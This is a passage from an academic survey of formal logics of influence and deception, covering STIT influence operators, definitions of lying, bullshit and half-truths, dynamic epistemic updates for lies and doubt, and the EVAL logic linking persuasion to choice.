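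Lorini and Sartor think that STIT is right about avoidability and that the contradiction is therefore correct. They also object that the BIAT logics of Pörn and Elgesem cannot represent time, although influence has to come before the act it influences. E_i E_j p is also unsatisfying because it covers hypnosis, threats, bribes and friendly requests alike, and is true in a model only because someone has written the right sets into f_i and f_j. A modeller cannot learn from the formula how the seller got the buyer to buy. The STIT proof gives at least a partial answer, since it implies that the seller must ensure something weaker than the purchase itself.

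### Influence through rational choice

Lorini and Sartor propose that i influences j by ensuring what j will do if j chooses rationally. They start from G. E. Moore's view that people act freely if they would have acted otherwise had they chosen to, even if something determined their choice. On their account, i can add or remove options for j, or change what those options are worth to j, as rewards and punishments do.

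To express this, they mark some of each agent's choices at each moment as rational, or preferred. Write Rat_j for "j's current choice is one of the marked ones". Then "i influences j to bring about p" has this definition:

[i infl j]p = [i stit]X(Rat_j → [j dstit]p)

In words, i sees to it that, at the next moment, if j's choice is rational, then j deliberately sees to it that p. Lorini and Sartor call the logic DR-STIT, for "deterministic time and rational choices", and give it a complete proof system.

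In one example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. Agent 1 eats one fruit, and then agent 2 eats one of the others. Agent 2 prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears.

| Agent 1 eats | Left for agent 2 | Agent 2's rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| apple | banana or pear | banana |
| banana | apple or pear | apple |
| pear | apple or banana | apple |

If agent 1 eats the apple, two histories remain. In one, agent 2 eats the banana, which is rational, and also deliberate because agent 2 could have eaten the pear. In the other, agent 2 eats the pear, which is not rational, so the conditional "if agent 2's choice is rational, agent 2 deliberately eats the banana" is true there as well. The conditional holds in both histories, so agent 1 has influenced agent 2 to eat the banana. The formula avoids the contradiction because agent 2 can still eat the pear, which makes eating the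 banana avoidable.

But on that history, agent 1 has influenced agent 2 to eat the banana, and agent 2 eats the pear. The operator describes pressure that would work on a rational target, and [i infl j]p does not imply that p comes about. In this respect it is weaker than both E_i E_j p and what people usually mean when they say that someone made someone else do something. To describe successful influence, we have to add that the target's next choice is rational.

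### Properties of the influence operator

Lorini and Sartor prove six properties of the operator:

- [i infl j]p implies [i stit]X◇¬p. After i has acted, the result that i wanted from j is still avoidable.
- If i influences j to bring about p and also influences j to bring about q, then i influences j to bring about both together.
- Nobody can influence anyone to bring about a logical truth.
- Nobody can influence anyone to bring about a contradiction.
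- [i infl j]p and [i infl k]¬p are never true together.
- [i infl j][j infl k]p is equivalent to [i infl j]X(Rat_k → [k dstit]p).

The converse of the second property fails. If the shop will be open whatever anyone does, a seller can influence a buyer to bring it about that the shop is open and the buyer buys, but cannot influence the buyer to bring it about that the shop is open.

The rule about conflicting results assumes independence and that every agent has at least one rational choice. If i had influenced j to bring about p and k to bring about ¬p, then j would have a rational choice that guarantees p and k would have one that guarantees ¬p. By independence, they could make these choices together, so p would be both true and false. An auctioneer with one painting can therefore influence two people to bid for it, but cannot influence each of them to become its only owner.

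The last property is that influencing one agent to influence a second does not necessarily ensure anything about the second agent. In Rudinow's case of the faked suicide attempt, the man influences the police officer to influence the psychiatrist, but an officer who does not choose rationally might walk away.

In the shopping example, suppose every rational choice open to the buyer empties the buyer's bank account, and some other choice would not. Under the operator, the seller has then influenced the buyer to empty the account, even if neither of them thought about the account. The operator inherits this consequence from STIT, and it is a reason to prefer a BIAT operator for what a manipulator deliberately brings about.

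#### Influencing someone not to act

Influence can also lead to inaction. In deliberative STIT, j refrains from bringing about p if j sees to it that j does not see to it that p, written [j dstit]¬[j dstit]p. By the truth conditions, this means that j does not deliberately see to it that p but could have done so by making a different choice. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard note that refraining from refraining is the same as doing.

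Replacing p with ¬[j dstit]p in the influence operator gives a formula for influencing j to refrain. A seller can satisfy it by talking a customer out of visiting the shop next door, but not by locking the customer in, because a customer who cannot go next door cannot refrain from going. Likewise, by eating the apple, agent 1 influences agent 2 to leave the pear but not to leave the apple, because agent 2 can no longer take the apple.

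#### Strong influence

Sometimes the target would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose agent 1 is allergic to apples and can eat only the banana or the pear. Agent 2, if rational, will eat the apple in either case. The operator still counts agent 1 as influencing agent 2 to eat it. For this reason Lorini and Sartor define strong influence, which adds a second condition:

[i infl j]p ∧ ¬□X(Rat_j → [j stit]p)

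The added condition rules out cases where a rational j would have seen to it that p whatever happened, such as the example in which agent 1 is allergic. In the original example, agent 1 still strongly influences agent 2 to eat the banana, because agent 2 would have preferred the apple if agent 1 had left it.

Lorini and Sartor describe strong influence as requiring that j would not have acted as it did if i had chosen differently. Their formula requires only that a rational j might not have acted that way under one of i's other choices. The difference resembles that between Kanger's "would" and Pörn's "might". Strong influence is therefore common. For example, if agent 1 has no allergy and politely eats the pear, agent 1 strongly influences agent 2 to eat the apple merely by leaving it on the table.

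### How much "rational" means

DR-STIT's only substantial requirement on rational choices is that every agent has at least one at every moment. The logic does not connect these choices to preferences over outcomes, as Lorini and Sartor acknowledge. In the fruit example, the modeller knows that agent 2 prefers bananas to pears and marks the choice of the banana as rational by hand. Marking the pear instead would give an equally legitimate model, in which agent 1 influences agent 2 to eat the pear.

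This is a weakness if the logic is meant to explain why the target acts, but it also lets the operator cover people who are predictable without being rational. Suppose a customer always accepts whatever option a website has already ticked. We can mark "accept the ticked option" as the customer's rational choice at every moment, and the website then influences the customer by ticking the expensive delivery. All six properties still hold, because their proofs don't depend on the marked choice being a good one. For the same reason, the operator can describe customers who buy Cohen's blue tranquillisers because the colour suggests calm.

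But a single mark cannot distinguish a customer who has reasons from one who has a habit. That difference matters to philosophers such as Noggle, who define manipulation as influence that works through a mistake. One remedy would be to use two marks, Rat_j for what is best by j's own standards and Hab_j for what j can be expected to do. Then i could see to it that j's habitual choice brings about p while j's rational choice does not. This is satisfiable if the two marks can fall on different choices. The logic would also need a rule that habits stay the same between moments, or a modeller could invent a new habit whenever an example required one.

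In a 2016 version of Lorini and Sartor's logic, rationality is just a special propositional variable. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin objected in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of ‘Seeing-to-it-that’* (2022) that this variable has no connection with the agent's choices, and replaced it with a formula that describes the results the agent wants. Their models record which facts each agent controls and which facts each agent is trying to change. A fact changes at the next step if someone who controls it tries to change it.

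In one example, the heating is off and the window is open. Agent 1 controls the heating and agent 2 controls the window. Agent 2 wants to save energy, so its choice is rational if at the next step the window is closed or the heating is off. Agent 1 turns on the heating. Agent 2 might do nothing, close the window at the same moment, or decide to close it at the next step. If agent 2 does nothing and the window stays open, its later choice is not rational. In the other two cases, agent 2 sees to it that the window is closed, though it could have left the window open or opened it again. Agent 1 has therefore influenced agent 2 to have the window closed. This result follows from what agent 2 wants, so the rational choices don't have to be marked by hand.

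The repair creates a new problem. If the window were jammed open and nobody could turn the heating off again, none of agent 2's choices would meet the fixed standard of rationality. "If agent 2's choice is rational, agent 2 deliberately sees to it that p" would then be true for every p, and agent 1 would count as influencing agent 2 to do anything, even the impossible. DR-STIT avoids this by requiring at least one rational choice at every moment. A formula for rationality needs a similar guarantee, which it could provide by describing the best result the agent can still reach.

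### What the operator leaves out

Whether the seller's lie influences the buyer to buy the faulty product depends on what counts as a rational choice. The buyer would not want the product if they knew about the fault. If a rational choice is the one with the best actual result for the buyer, buying is irrational, and the lie does not influence the buyer to buy. If a rational choice is the best one given what the buyer believes, the lie does influence the buyer. Only the second definition is useful for studying deception, but it requires an account of how beliefs determine choices, and DR-STIT has no operators for belief.

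The operator also leaves out knowledge, intention and concealment. In the fruit example, agent 1 might know nothing of agent 2's preferences and simply like apples. The operator applies to the armed robber if handing over the wallet is the passer-by's only rational choice, and equally to the friend who asks for help with moving house if helping is the only choice the other friend would prefer. It can also apply to the guilt-tripping mother and to the shop's layout software. This breadth is acceptable because Lorini and Sartor are defining influence, which they intend to cover requests, orders, advice, threats and bribes. They do not define manipulation or claim to.

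The operator is also too narrow for some kinds of influence. It requires i to guarantee that every rational choice of j's leads to p, whatever the other agents do at the same time. If buying and declining are both rational for the customer, even effective advertising doesn't count as influencing the customer to buy. A sales pitch also doesn't count if a rival could have defeated it by cutting prices at the same moment. A website that raises the share of visitors who buy from two percent to five has not influenced any of them in this sense, unless the model is detailed enough to pick out the visitors whose choice the website changed. Much of the worry about online manipulation is about this kind of statistical influence.

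## Changing another agent's beliefs: lies, bluffs and omissions

Lorini and Sartor's influence operator cannot describe a lie, because their logic has no operators for belief. Logicians have modelled lying with static logics, which describe what liars believe and intend when they speak, and with dynamic logics, which describe how a lie changes the target's beliefs. Both have to drop the assumption, common in computer science, that speakers are sincere. For example, in FIPA-ACL, a language for messages between software agents, a sender can "inform" another agent of something only if the sender believes it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) points out that this rule makes every well-formed assertion in FIPA-ACL sincere.

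### What the liar believes and intends

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use three operators:

- B_i φ means that i believes φ;
- I_i φ means that i intends that φ;
- C_ij φ means that i communicates φ to j, in words or otherwise.

All three operators are normal, and belief obeys KD45. Further axioms make agents aware of their own intentions and communications, so any agent who lies in this logic believes that they are lying.

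The first definition of lying comes from the philosopher James Edwin Mahon. To lie is to tell someone something that one believes to be false, intending them to believe it:

LIE_ij(σ) = C_ij σ ∧ B_i ¬σ ∧ I_i B_j σ

A lie doesn't have to be false. If a seller thinks a product is faulty but says it is sound, the seller is lying even if the product is sound. The target doesn't have to believe the lie either.

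Mahon's second definition covers cases such as a crime boss who discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss intends the agent to believe that the boss believes this. He cannot intend the agent to believe it himself, because the agent knows it is false. Sakama and colleagues therefore add a second kind of lie, which replaces I_i B_j σ with I_i B_j B_i σ.

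A lie of the second kind about σ is also a lie of the first kind about B_i σ, if people who communicate σ also communicate that they believe σ. Under this assumption, the boss communicates B_i σ. He believes that B_i σ is false, because he believes ¬σ and is aware of his own beliefs, and he intends the agent to believe B_i σ.

Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk without concern for the truth. Sakama and colleagues define it as communicating something without believing either it or its negation:

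BS_ij(σ) = C_ij σ ∧ ¬B_i σ ∧ ¬B_i ¬σ

A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product is bullshitting, and probably intends the customer to believe the praise. A financial consultant who charges by the hour may not care whether the client believes the advice. The definition of bullshitting covers both cases, and Sakama and colleagues call the salesperson's kind intentional.

It is a theorem that if i communicates σ and intends j to believe it, then i is either communicating sincerely, lying or intentionally bullshitting, and never more than one of these. This holds because i either believes σ, believes ¬σ or believes neither, and the consistency axiom prevents i from believing both.

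### Omissions and half-truths

Withholding information means not communicating something one believes, with the intention that the target not believe it:

WI_ij(σ) = ¬C_ij σ ∧ B_i σ ∧ I_i ¬B_j σ

Withholding information requires less than concealing it. A seller who withholds news of a fault only has to keep quiet, and does not have to ensure that the buyer never finds out. Withholding is not always wrong. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a householder who doesn't tell a burglar where the valuables are. They add that withholding is wrong when there is a promise or a professional duty to inform, but their logic has no operator for obligation.

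For half-truths, their example is John, who wants to marry his girlfriend Mary. He tells her that he has a permanent job, and leaves out that the company is nearly bankrupt. Let σ be "John has a permanent job" and δ be "John will have a stable income". Telling a half-truth about σ in order to suggest δ has these parts:

- i sincerely communicates σ and intends j to believe it: C_ij σ ∧ B_i σ ∧ I_i B_j σ;
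- i believes that δ is false, does not communicate this, and intends j to believe δ: B_i ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ij ¬δ ∧ I_i B_j δ;
- i does not believe that j already believes δ, but believes that j takes σ to imply δ: ¬B_i B_j δ ∧ B_i B_j(σ → δ).

A half-truth about σ cannot also be a lie about σ, because i would have to believe both σ and ¬σ. But every half-truth withholds ¬δ, and every lie about σ withholds ¬σ. If i lies that σ, then i believes ¬σ but does not communicate it, because communication is consistent. And i intends j to believe σ, which implies that i intends j not to believe ¬σ.

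These definitions split the test case of truthful but selective disclosure into two kinds. A seller who mentions that a product passed inspection, hoping the buyer will wrongly conclude that it has no fault, tells a half-truth. The customer in Franke and van Rooij's example loses out without believing anything false, so there is no false conclusion to serve as δ. That seller only withholds the product's true condition, which is not a half-truth.

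The contract whose clauses have a hidden consequence is harder to formalize. Because C_ij is a normal modal operator, a seller who communicates the clauses also communicates their consequence, so the logic cannot represent the seller as withholding it. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that the operator is too strong in this way.

They also rank the four acts, with maxims that advise agents not to lie if bullshit would achieve the objective, and to prefer half-truths to everything else. This ranking makes sense if dishonesty means asserting things one doesn't believe. But it is poor advice about manipulation, because an agent could follow it and still mislead a target just as badly, while being able to defend every sentence it spoke.

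None of the definitions requires the target to believe anything afterwards. Sakama and colleagues exclude this on purpose, since whether someone has lied depends only on the speaker. For deception, which has to succeed, they sketch a further operator that makes the target's belief a consequence of the lie. They also discuss a definition by Firozabadi and colleagues, who wrote about fraud in trade. It uses the BIAT operator E_i:

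B_i ¬σ ∧ E_i B_j σ

The formula means that i believes σ is false and brings it about that j believes σ. Sakama and colleagues object that it leaves out how i does this.

### How an announcement changes the model

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) uses dynamic epistemic logic to treat a lie as an action that turns one possible-worlds model into another. Here [lie_i φ]ψ means "after i lies that φ, ψ is true", and [tell_i φ]ψ and [bluff_i φ]ψ are the corresponding formulas for honest announcements and bluffs. An honest speaker believes φ beforehand, a liar believes ¬φ, and a bluffer believes neither, so bluffing is the same as bullshit in Sakama and colleagues' sense. Van Ditmarsch leaves out the speaker's intention.

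All three kinds of announcement change the model in the same way:

- the speaker's relation stays as it was;
- the target's relation loses every arrow that leads to a world where the speaker does not believe φ.

The target hears the same words in each case and takes the speaker to be honest.

To model a lie, let p again be "the product has a fault", and suppose the buyer does not know whether the seller has inspected it. The model then needs four worlds.

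| World | Is there a fault? | The seller believes | Saying "there is no fault" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | there is a fault | a lie |
| v | no | there is no fault | honest |
| w′ | yes | neither | a bluff |
| v′ | no | neither | a bluff |

The seller's relation is S_i(w) = {w}, S_i(v) = {v} and S_i(w′) = S_i(v′) = {w′, v′}. At every world, the buyer considers all four worlds possible. Let w be the actual world. Before the seller speaks, B_i p is true at w, while B_j p and B_j ¬p are both false.

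The seller now says that there is no fault. The only world where the seller believes ¬p is v, so the buyer loses the arrows to w, w′ and v′. From every world, S_j is now {v}. At w, this has the following results:

- B_j ¬p is true, because p is false at v. The buyer believes that there is no fault.
- B_j B_i ¬p is true, because the seller believes ¬p at v. The buyer believes that the seller was honest.
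- B_i p is still true, and so is B_i B_j ¬p. The seller still believes that there is a fault, and believes that the lie has worked.

So [lie_i ¬p]B_j ¬p is true at w. The buyer's false belief was an assumption of the two-world model of the sale, but here the lie produces it. The buyer would end up with the same belief if the actual world were v, w′ or v′.

The update deletes arrows because deleting worlds would not work for lies. An older logic, for truthful public announcements, deletes every world where the announcement is false, which after a lie could include the actual world. The update must also keep the seller's own arrows. If we modelled the lie as an outside observer publicly and falsely announcing that the seller believes there is no fault, the update would delete the seller's arrow from w to w and leave the seller with inconsistent beliefs.

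One axiom describes the effect of a lie on the target:

[lie_i φ]B_j ψ ↔ (B_i ¬φ → B_j [tell_i φ]ψ)

If i is in a position to lie that φ, then j believes ψ after the lie exactly when j already believes that ψ would be true after an honest announcement of φ.

A drawback of focusing on the update is that half-truths are no longer a separate category. John's remark to Mary counts as an honest announcement from which she draws a false conclusion. Silence usually has no effect on the model, but van Ditmarsch points out that people can lie by doing nothing if everyone knows when they ought to act. If the buyer and the seller both know that sellers must report faults, a seller who keeps quiet has in effect announced that there are none.

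### A target who already believes the opposite

Suppose a review has convinced the buyer that the product is faulty, so that S_j(w) = {w}. The seller's lie deletes the arrow from w to itself, leaving S_j(w) empty. B_j q is then true for every formula q, since the buyer considers no world possible where q is false. The buyer believes that the product is faulty, that it is sound, and everything else the language can express. This violates the consistency axiom for belief, and real people do not respond to an implausible sales pitch this way.

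One repair is to make targets sceptical, so that they reject an announcement if they already believe the opposite and otherwise accept it as before. Sceptical targets can still learn from a failed lie, as van Ditmarsch shows with an old riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private, and both know that the two numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, but Anne claims to know Bill's number. She could know it only if she had 0, and Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, so he does not believe her.

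Bill's opinion about the numbers stays the same, but his beliefs about Anne's beliefs change. If Anne had 4, she would know that Bill had 3 or 5 and that he would see through the claim. If she has 2, for all she knows Bill has 1 and will be fooled. Her attempt therefore gives Bill a reason to think that she has 2. This step is informal because it assumes that Anne wanted to fool Bill, and the logic does not represent what she wanted.

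The other repair lets targets change their minds. In a plausibility model, agents rank the worlds they consider possible and believe whatever is true in the most plausible ones. The buyer who has read the review ranks the world with the fault first, but still considers the other world possible. The lie reverses the ranking, so the buyer now believes that the product is sound, and these beliefs remain consistent. According to Sakama and colleagues, Baltag and Smets apply the same idea to actions. In their logic, a trusting target finds it more plausible that the speaker is telling the truth than lying. The lie still fails if the target knows that the statement is false.

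Van Ditmarsch thinks that when an announcement contradicts an agent's beliefs, having the agent believe everything is too strong a response, and having it always refuse the announcement is too weak. Plausibility models, which let agents revise their beliefs, suit deception better because successful con artists often overturn what their targets believed. But the modeller has to decide beforehand which targets will give in. Neither permanent refusal nor plausibility models explain why one buyer trusts the seller over the review and another does not.

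### Lies that become true

Some lies become true because someone tells them. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, study these in a logic where the speaker is outside the model, so lying just means announcing something false. The formula [φ]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". A formula φ is a true lie if ¬φ → [φ]φ is valid.

The claim "the product is sound or you believe that it is" can be written as ¬p ∨ B_j ¬p. Suppose that only w and v are possible and that the buyer is undecided between them. The claim is false at w, where there is a fault and the buyer does not believe the product is sound, but it is true at v. Announcing the claim therefore deletes the buyer's arrows to w. The buyer now believes that the product is sound, which makes the claim true at w, although the product is still faulty.

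The trick depends on buyers being aware of their own beliefs. A buyer who is aware of not believing that the product is sound considers possible only worlds where "you believe that it is" is false. After the announcement, the buyer therefore considers possible only worlds where the product is sound. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that if a logic puts no conditions on the belief relation, its only true lies are the trivial case of logical truths, which are never false.

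The number riddle contains a more natural example. This time Anne honestly says that she does not know Bill's number, so Bill learns that she does not have 0. Bill then falsely claims to know her number. He would know it if he had 1, so Anne concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. She is mistaken, but Bill learns from her reply that her number is 2, because she could not have believed him if it were 4.

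Ågotnes and colleagues also adapt a Chinese folktale about two people who are in love but too shy to admit it. Each will go to a party only if the other is going, and at first neither plans to. Their friend Mei privately tells each of them that the other will be there. Both change their minds and go. A seller who tells every customer that a product is selling fast might make that true in much the same way.

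True lies are a reason to define deception by what the speaker believes when speaking. If deception required the target to end up with a false belief, Mei would not have deceived her friends. We also cannot always test whether a lie worked by asking whether the target believes what the liar said. Suppose the seller lies that "the product is sound, and you don't believe it". A buyer who is deceived now believes that the product is sound, and so can no longer consistently believe the whole sentence.

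### Planting doubt

Manipulators often need only to remove one of the target's beliefs. A seller, for example, may just want a customer to stop being sure that a rival's product is sound. Ordinary announcements cannot do this because they only delete arrows, and doubt requires adding one to a world the customer had ruled out. Logicians call the removal of a belief contraction, and much of the field still lacks an account of it. For example, *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) analyses lying in logics that tolerate contradictions but leaves contraction to future work.

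In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) show that plausibility models do not fully solve the problem. In their example, Alice believes that she locked her office, Bob tells her that the door might be open, and she suspends judgement. The seller's hint has the same structure. Let r be "the rival's product is sound", which is true at x and false at y. The customer ranks x above y before the hint and should rank them equally after it.

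The standard way of updating a plausibility model attaches an event to each world and ranks the events. The world with the more plausible event comes first, and if the events are equally plausible, the worlds keep their old ranking. If world x starts ahead of world y, this update cannot make them tied, because x stays ahead when their events are tied and one world comes out ahead when they are not. Attaching several events to each world, which creates copies of it, does not help. Every copy of y would then need an even more plausible copy of y, so the ranking would have no top. This limitation comes from the update method, since a plausibility model can have x and y tied.

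Belardinelli and Zhang go back to ordinary possible-worlds models and add arrows. Their hedged announcement that φ might be false works as follows:

- if an agent believes φ at a world, the agent's relation gains an arrow from that world to every world where φ is false;
- if the agent does not believe φ there, the agent's arrows from that world stay as they were.

The customer believes r at both worlds, so S_j(x) = S_j(y) = {x}. After the seller remarks that r might be false, both sets become {x, y}. The customer no longer believes the rival's product is sound, but does not believe that it is faulty either.

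When φ contains no belief operators, a hedged announcement always removes the belief in φ, unless φ is true at every world in the model. It also never adds a belief about the facts. When φ is itself about beliefs, the announcement can fail to remove the belief in φ. For example, if Bob tells Alice that she might be wrong to believe that the door is closed, she stops believing that it is closed. She then has no belief to be wrong about, so she still believes that she is not wrong.

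The operation can also remove too much. Suppose the customer had ruled out a third world in the model, where the rival's product is faulty and also arrives late. The hint about the fault makes the customer consider this world possible again, so the customer is no longer sure that the delivery will be on time. A real customer might react this way to a damaging rumour, but in this logic every customer must react this way.

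Belardinelli and Zhang also define a more general logic that allows private hints. If Bob takes Alice aside and gives her a hint while their friend Clark is distracted, Alice loses her belief, but Clark still thinks she has it. A manipulator would need such hints to isolate a target from friends who might object. The simpler logic does not model the speaker, so it cannot distinguish honest from dishonest doubt. The general logic can set conditions on events, so one could represent dishonest doubt by adding the condition that the speaker believes r. Such a speaker, like someone who withholds r, would believe r and intend the target not to believe it.

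### What the target does next

These logics all describe the change in the target's beliefs, but none of them explains how the new belief leads to an action. The clearest example is Sakama and colleagues' formula for a lie with an objective. In their example, a salesperson wants a customer to buy a product and believes that the customer believes "high quality → buy". The salesperson therefore communicates "high quality" while believing that the quality is not high. But the objective is written as I_i B_j buy, which means that the salesperson intends the customer to believe "buy", and the customer can believe this without having bought the product.

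In the party story, the friends do act, but only because Ågotnes and colleagues add a separate step. After the lies, a rule makes "Yingtai goes" true if Yingtai believes that Shanbo is going, and another rule does the same for Shanbo. The rules specify what the friends will do without deriving it from what they want. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) mentions a similar problem for future work, in which malicious voters lie about their preferences to influence how others vote. A model of this would have to connect the honest voters' beliefs to their votes.

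Sometimes the content of the message does not matter. In a Chinese legend that Ågotnes and colleagues discuss, the general Sun Bin prepares an ambush and carves "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree. His enemy Pang Juan lights a torch to read the words. The light gives away his position, Sun Bin's troops attack, and Pang Juan kills himself under the tree. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that he would still have died if the carving had said the moon was made of green cheese, so the story only looks like a case of a true lie. Sun Bin's plan depended on Pang Juan lighting a torch, but an announcement logic represents only what Pang Juan learned from reading the words.

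## From changed beliefs to changed choices

A lie that sells a product changes what the buyer believes, and therefore what the buyer does. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) describes both changes in one logic, EVAL (Epistemic Volitional Action Logic). With an earlier operator by Lorini and Sartor, who also worked on EVAL, the modeller had to mark an agent's rational choices by hand. In EVAL, these choices follow from the agent's beliefs and desires, so a lie can change which choices are rational.

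The paper's running example concerns John, who has back pain and looks for advice on medical websites. A bot tells him that a fairly priced drug will remove all his pain and that he can take it for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. The bot knows that the drug is addictive. (Bonnet and colleagues use words such as "knows" for software only as shorthand.) John buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so John stops taking them.

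### Actions, histories and updates

STIT describes a choice only by what it guarantees, whereas EVAL also names the action. At each step, every agent performs one action from a finite list, such as "suggest", "take", "hide" or "skip", and these together form a joint action. A history is an infinite sequence of joint actions.

Bonnet and colleagues assume that every agent likes one thing and dislikes one thing. A history is good for agents who get what they like and avoid what they dislike, bad for agents who do neither, and neutral otherwise. Each agent finds some histories plausible. B_i p means that p is true in every plausible world that i cannot rule out.

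Rules specify which facts an action changes. If John has the drug and takes it, it becomes true that he has ingested it. If Ann hides the pills, he no longer has them. The bot's suggestion changes no material fact, and affects John only because he learns that the bot made it. After each joint action, the model drops the worlds where the agents did something else, so every agent learns what the others have just done.

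Sometimes this removes every world an agent found plausible. All the agent's remaining worlds then become plausible, so the agent believes only what it knows. A manipulator could therefore erase all of a target's beliefs that aren't knowledge by doing something the target thought implausible, though real surprises rarely have such a drastic effect.

### Knowing what one is doing

In EVAL, K_i stands for *ex ante* knowledge, which is what agent i knows regardless of what i is about to choose. This knowledge is the same on every history through a moment, and whatever an agent knows is true, so K_i p implies □p, meaning that p is settled. K_i therefore cannot be used to describe intentional action. If the bot knew *ex ante* that it was deliberately persuading John, it would be settled that John will be persuaded, but deliberative STIT requires that the result is not settled.

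Bonnet and colleagues therefore define a second kind of knowledge, which takes the agent's own choice into account. If agent i is doing action a, then K_i^post p is true when K_i(choose_i(a) → p) is true, where choose_i(a) means "i does a now". The bot can know in this sense that it is persuading John, because it knows that its suggestion will persuade him.

Bonnet and colleagues call this *ex post* knowledge. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) calls knowledge at this stage *ex interim* and reserves *ex post* for what agents know after everyone's choices become known. In its example, Luther has to cut one of two wires on a bomb. The red wire is the better bet, but cutting it sets off the bomb unless a colleague has activated a safety mechanism, and the colleague has failed to do so. In one version,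 Luther does not know the mechanism is inactive and cuts the red wire. In another, he knows, is secretly working for the terrorists, and cuts the red wire to cause an explosion. He sees to it that the bomb explodes in both versions, but he does so knowingly only in the second.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to logics in which agents always know which action they have chosen, since someone who can't tell two detonators apart might activate the safety mechanism on one without knowing which. EVAL also assumes that agents know which action they have chosen. A modeller can partly avoid the problem by naming actions after differences the agent can detect. For example, the shop's software in the case of unintended influence would have the action "show layout 12" rather than "show the layout that makes customers anxious".

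Knowingly bringing about an outcome is different from intending it, but EVAL cannot distinguish the two. If a seller influences a buyer to make a purchase, knowing that it will empty the buyer's bank account, then in EVAL the seller also influences the buyer to empty the account, even if that is only a foreseen side effect.

### Optimists and pessimists

EVAL has two standards of rationality. An optimist judges each option by its best plausible outcome, and a pessimist judges each option by its worst. Count a good history as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a bad one as −1:

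- a choice is optimistically rational if no available choice has a higher maximum over the plausible histories in which the agent makes it;
- a choice is pessimistically rational if no available choice has a higher minimum over those histories.

Suppose a buyer thinks that a new phone could turn out well (1) or badly (−1), and that keeping the old one would be neutral (0). An optimist compares the best outcomes and buys the phone, because 1 is more than 0. A pessimist compares the worst outcomes and keeps the old one, because 0 is more than −1. The choice doesn't depend on probabilities, so a remote chance of success counts as much as near certainty unless the buyer finds success implausible.

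Rat_j now means that j's current choice is rational by whichever standard applies. Both standards depend on what the agent believes, so buying a faulty product can be rational for a buyer who believes it is sound.

### Persuasion, influence and deception

The three main definitions are:

Persuades(i, j, p) = K_i^post [i dstit]X B_j p

Influences(i, j, p) = K_i^post [i dstit]X(Rat_j → [j stit]p)

Deceives(i, j, p) = Persuades(i, j, p) ∧ B_i X¬p

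To persuade is to knowingly and deliberately see to it that the target will believe p at the next moment. The target may already believe p, as long as the persuader's action affects whether the belief lasts. To deceive is to persuade the target of p while believing that p will be false. To influence is to knowingly and deliberately see to it that the target, if rational, will see to it that p.

The definition of influence differs from Lorini and Sartor's 2014 operator in three ways. The influencer must know about the influence. The influencer must also make a difference to what a rational target would do, which Lorini and Sartor required only for strong influence. Finally, the target's action is expressed as [j stit]p instead of [j dstit]p, so the target no longer needs an alternative.

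Bonnet and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deception by what the deceiver thinks it will do to the target:

- malevolent: Deceives(i, j, p) ∧ B_i X(B_j p → bad_j);
- benevolent: Deceives(i, j, p) ∧ B_i X(B_j p → good_j);
- reckless: Deceives(i, j, p) ∧ ¬K_i^post X(B_j p → good_j) ∧ ¬K_i^post X(B_j p → bad_j).

A charlatan who sells a miracle cure for baldness is malevolent. An atheist philosopher who persuades people that good conduct leads to heaven, so that they will behave well, is benevolent.

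These formulas do not quite match their names. Their arrows are ordinary conditionals, which are true whenever their second part is true. A doctor who tells a dying patient a comforting lie, and who believes the rest of the patient's life will be bad whatever the patient believes, therefore counts as a malevolent deceiver. Avoiding this would require comparing the patient's future with what it would have been without the lie.

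The definition of recklessness is also too broad. It covers a prankster who knows that a prank will make no difference to anyone, because the prankster knows neither that the result will be good nor that it will be bad. And because this definition refers to knowledge while the other two definitions refer to belief, a deceiver who believes that a lie will be harmful, but does not know it, is both malevolent and reckless.

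### How persuasion leads to influence

According to the paper's main theorem about influence, someone who persuades an optimist that only one option is good thereby influences the optimist to take it. Its premises are:

1. i persuades j that doing a could plausibly turn out well for j, and that nothing else j might do would turn out well.
2. i knows that j will be optimistically rational at the next moment.
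3. i knows that j will be able to do a at the next moment.

The conclusion is Influences(i, j, choose_j(a)), with Rat_j read as optimistic rationality. The argument goes as follows:

1. After i's action, the best plausible outcome of a is good for j, and the best plausible outcome of any other option is at most neutral.
2. Since j can do a, any other choice would not be optimistically rational.
3. So if j's choice is rational, j does a, and thereby sees to it that j does a.
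4. Given i's own choice, i knows all this. So i knowingly sees to it that j, if rational, does a.
5. It remains to show that i does so deliberately, which requires that a rational j might otherwise not have done a.

The premises do not guarantee the last step, in which Bonnet and colleagues move from deliberately causing the belief to deliberately causing the choice. In deliberative STIT, an agent can deliberately cause a result without deliberately causing its consequences. Suppose a customer's fridge has broken. If the seller says nothing, the customer expects a new fridge to be neutral and going without one to be bad. If the seller praises the new fridge, the customer thinks it could be good. The seller has persuaded the customer, but an optimistic customer would have bought the fridge anyway, so the seller has not influenced the choice. The theorem therefore also needs the premise that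 i knows j might not rationally have chosen a anyway.

The second premise, by contrast, is unnecessary and has an unwelcome consequence. If i knows *ex ante* that j will choose rationally, then j does so on every history. Once i has persuaded j, only a is rational, so j does a on every remaining history and has no other option. We can drop the premise because the definition of influence already contains the condition "if j is rational". To conclude that j will do a, we need only add that j will in fact choose rationally.

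With these changes the theorem is sound, and it applies to honest advice as well as to lies. An optimist only has to believe that *a* could plausibly turn out well. A lottery company can therefore influence an optimist while stating the odds correctly.

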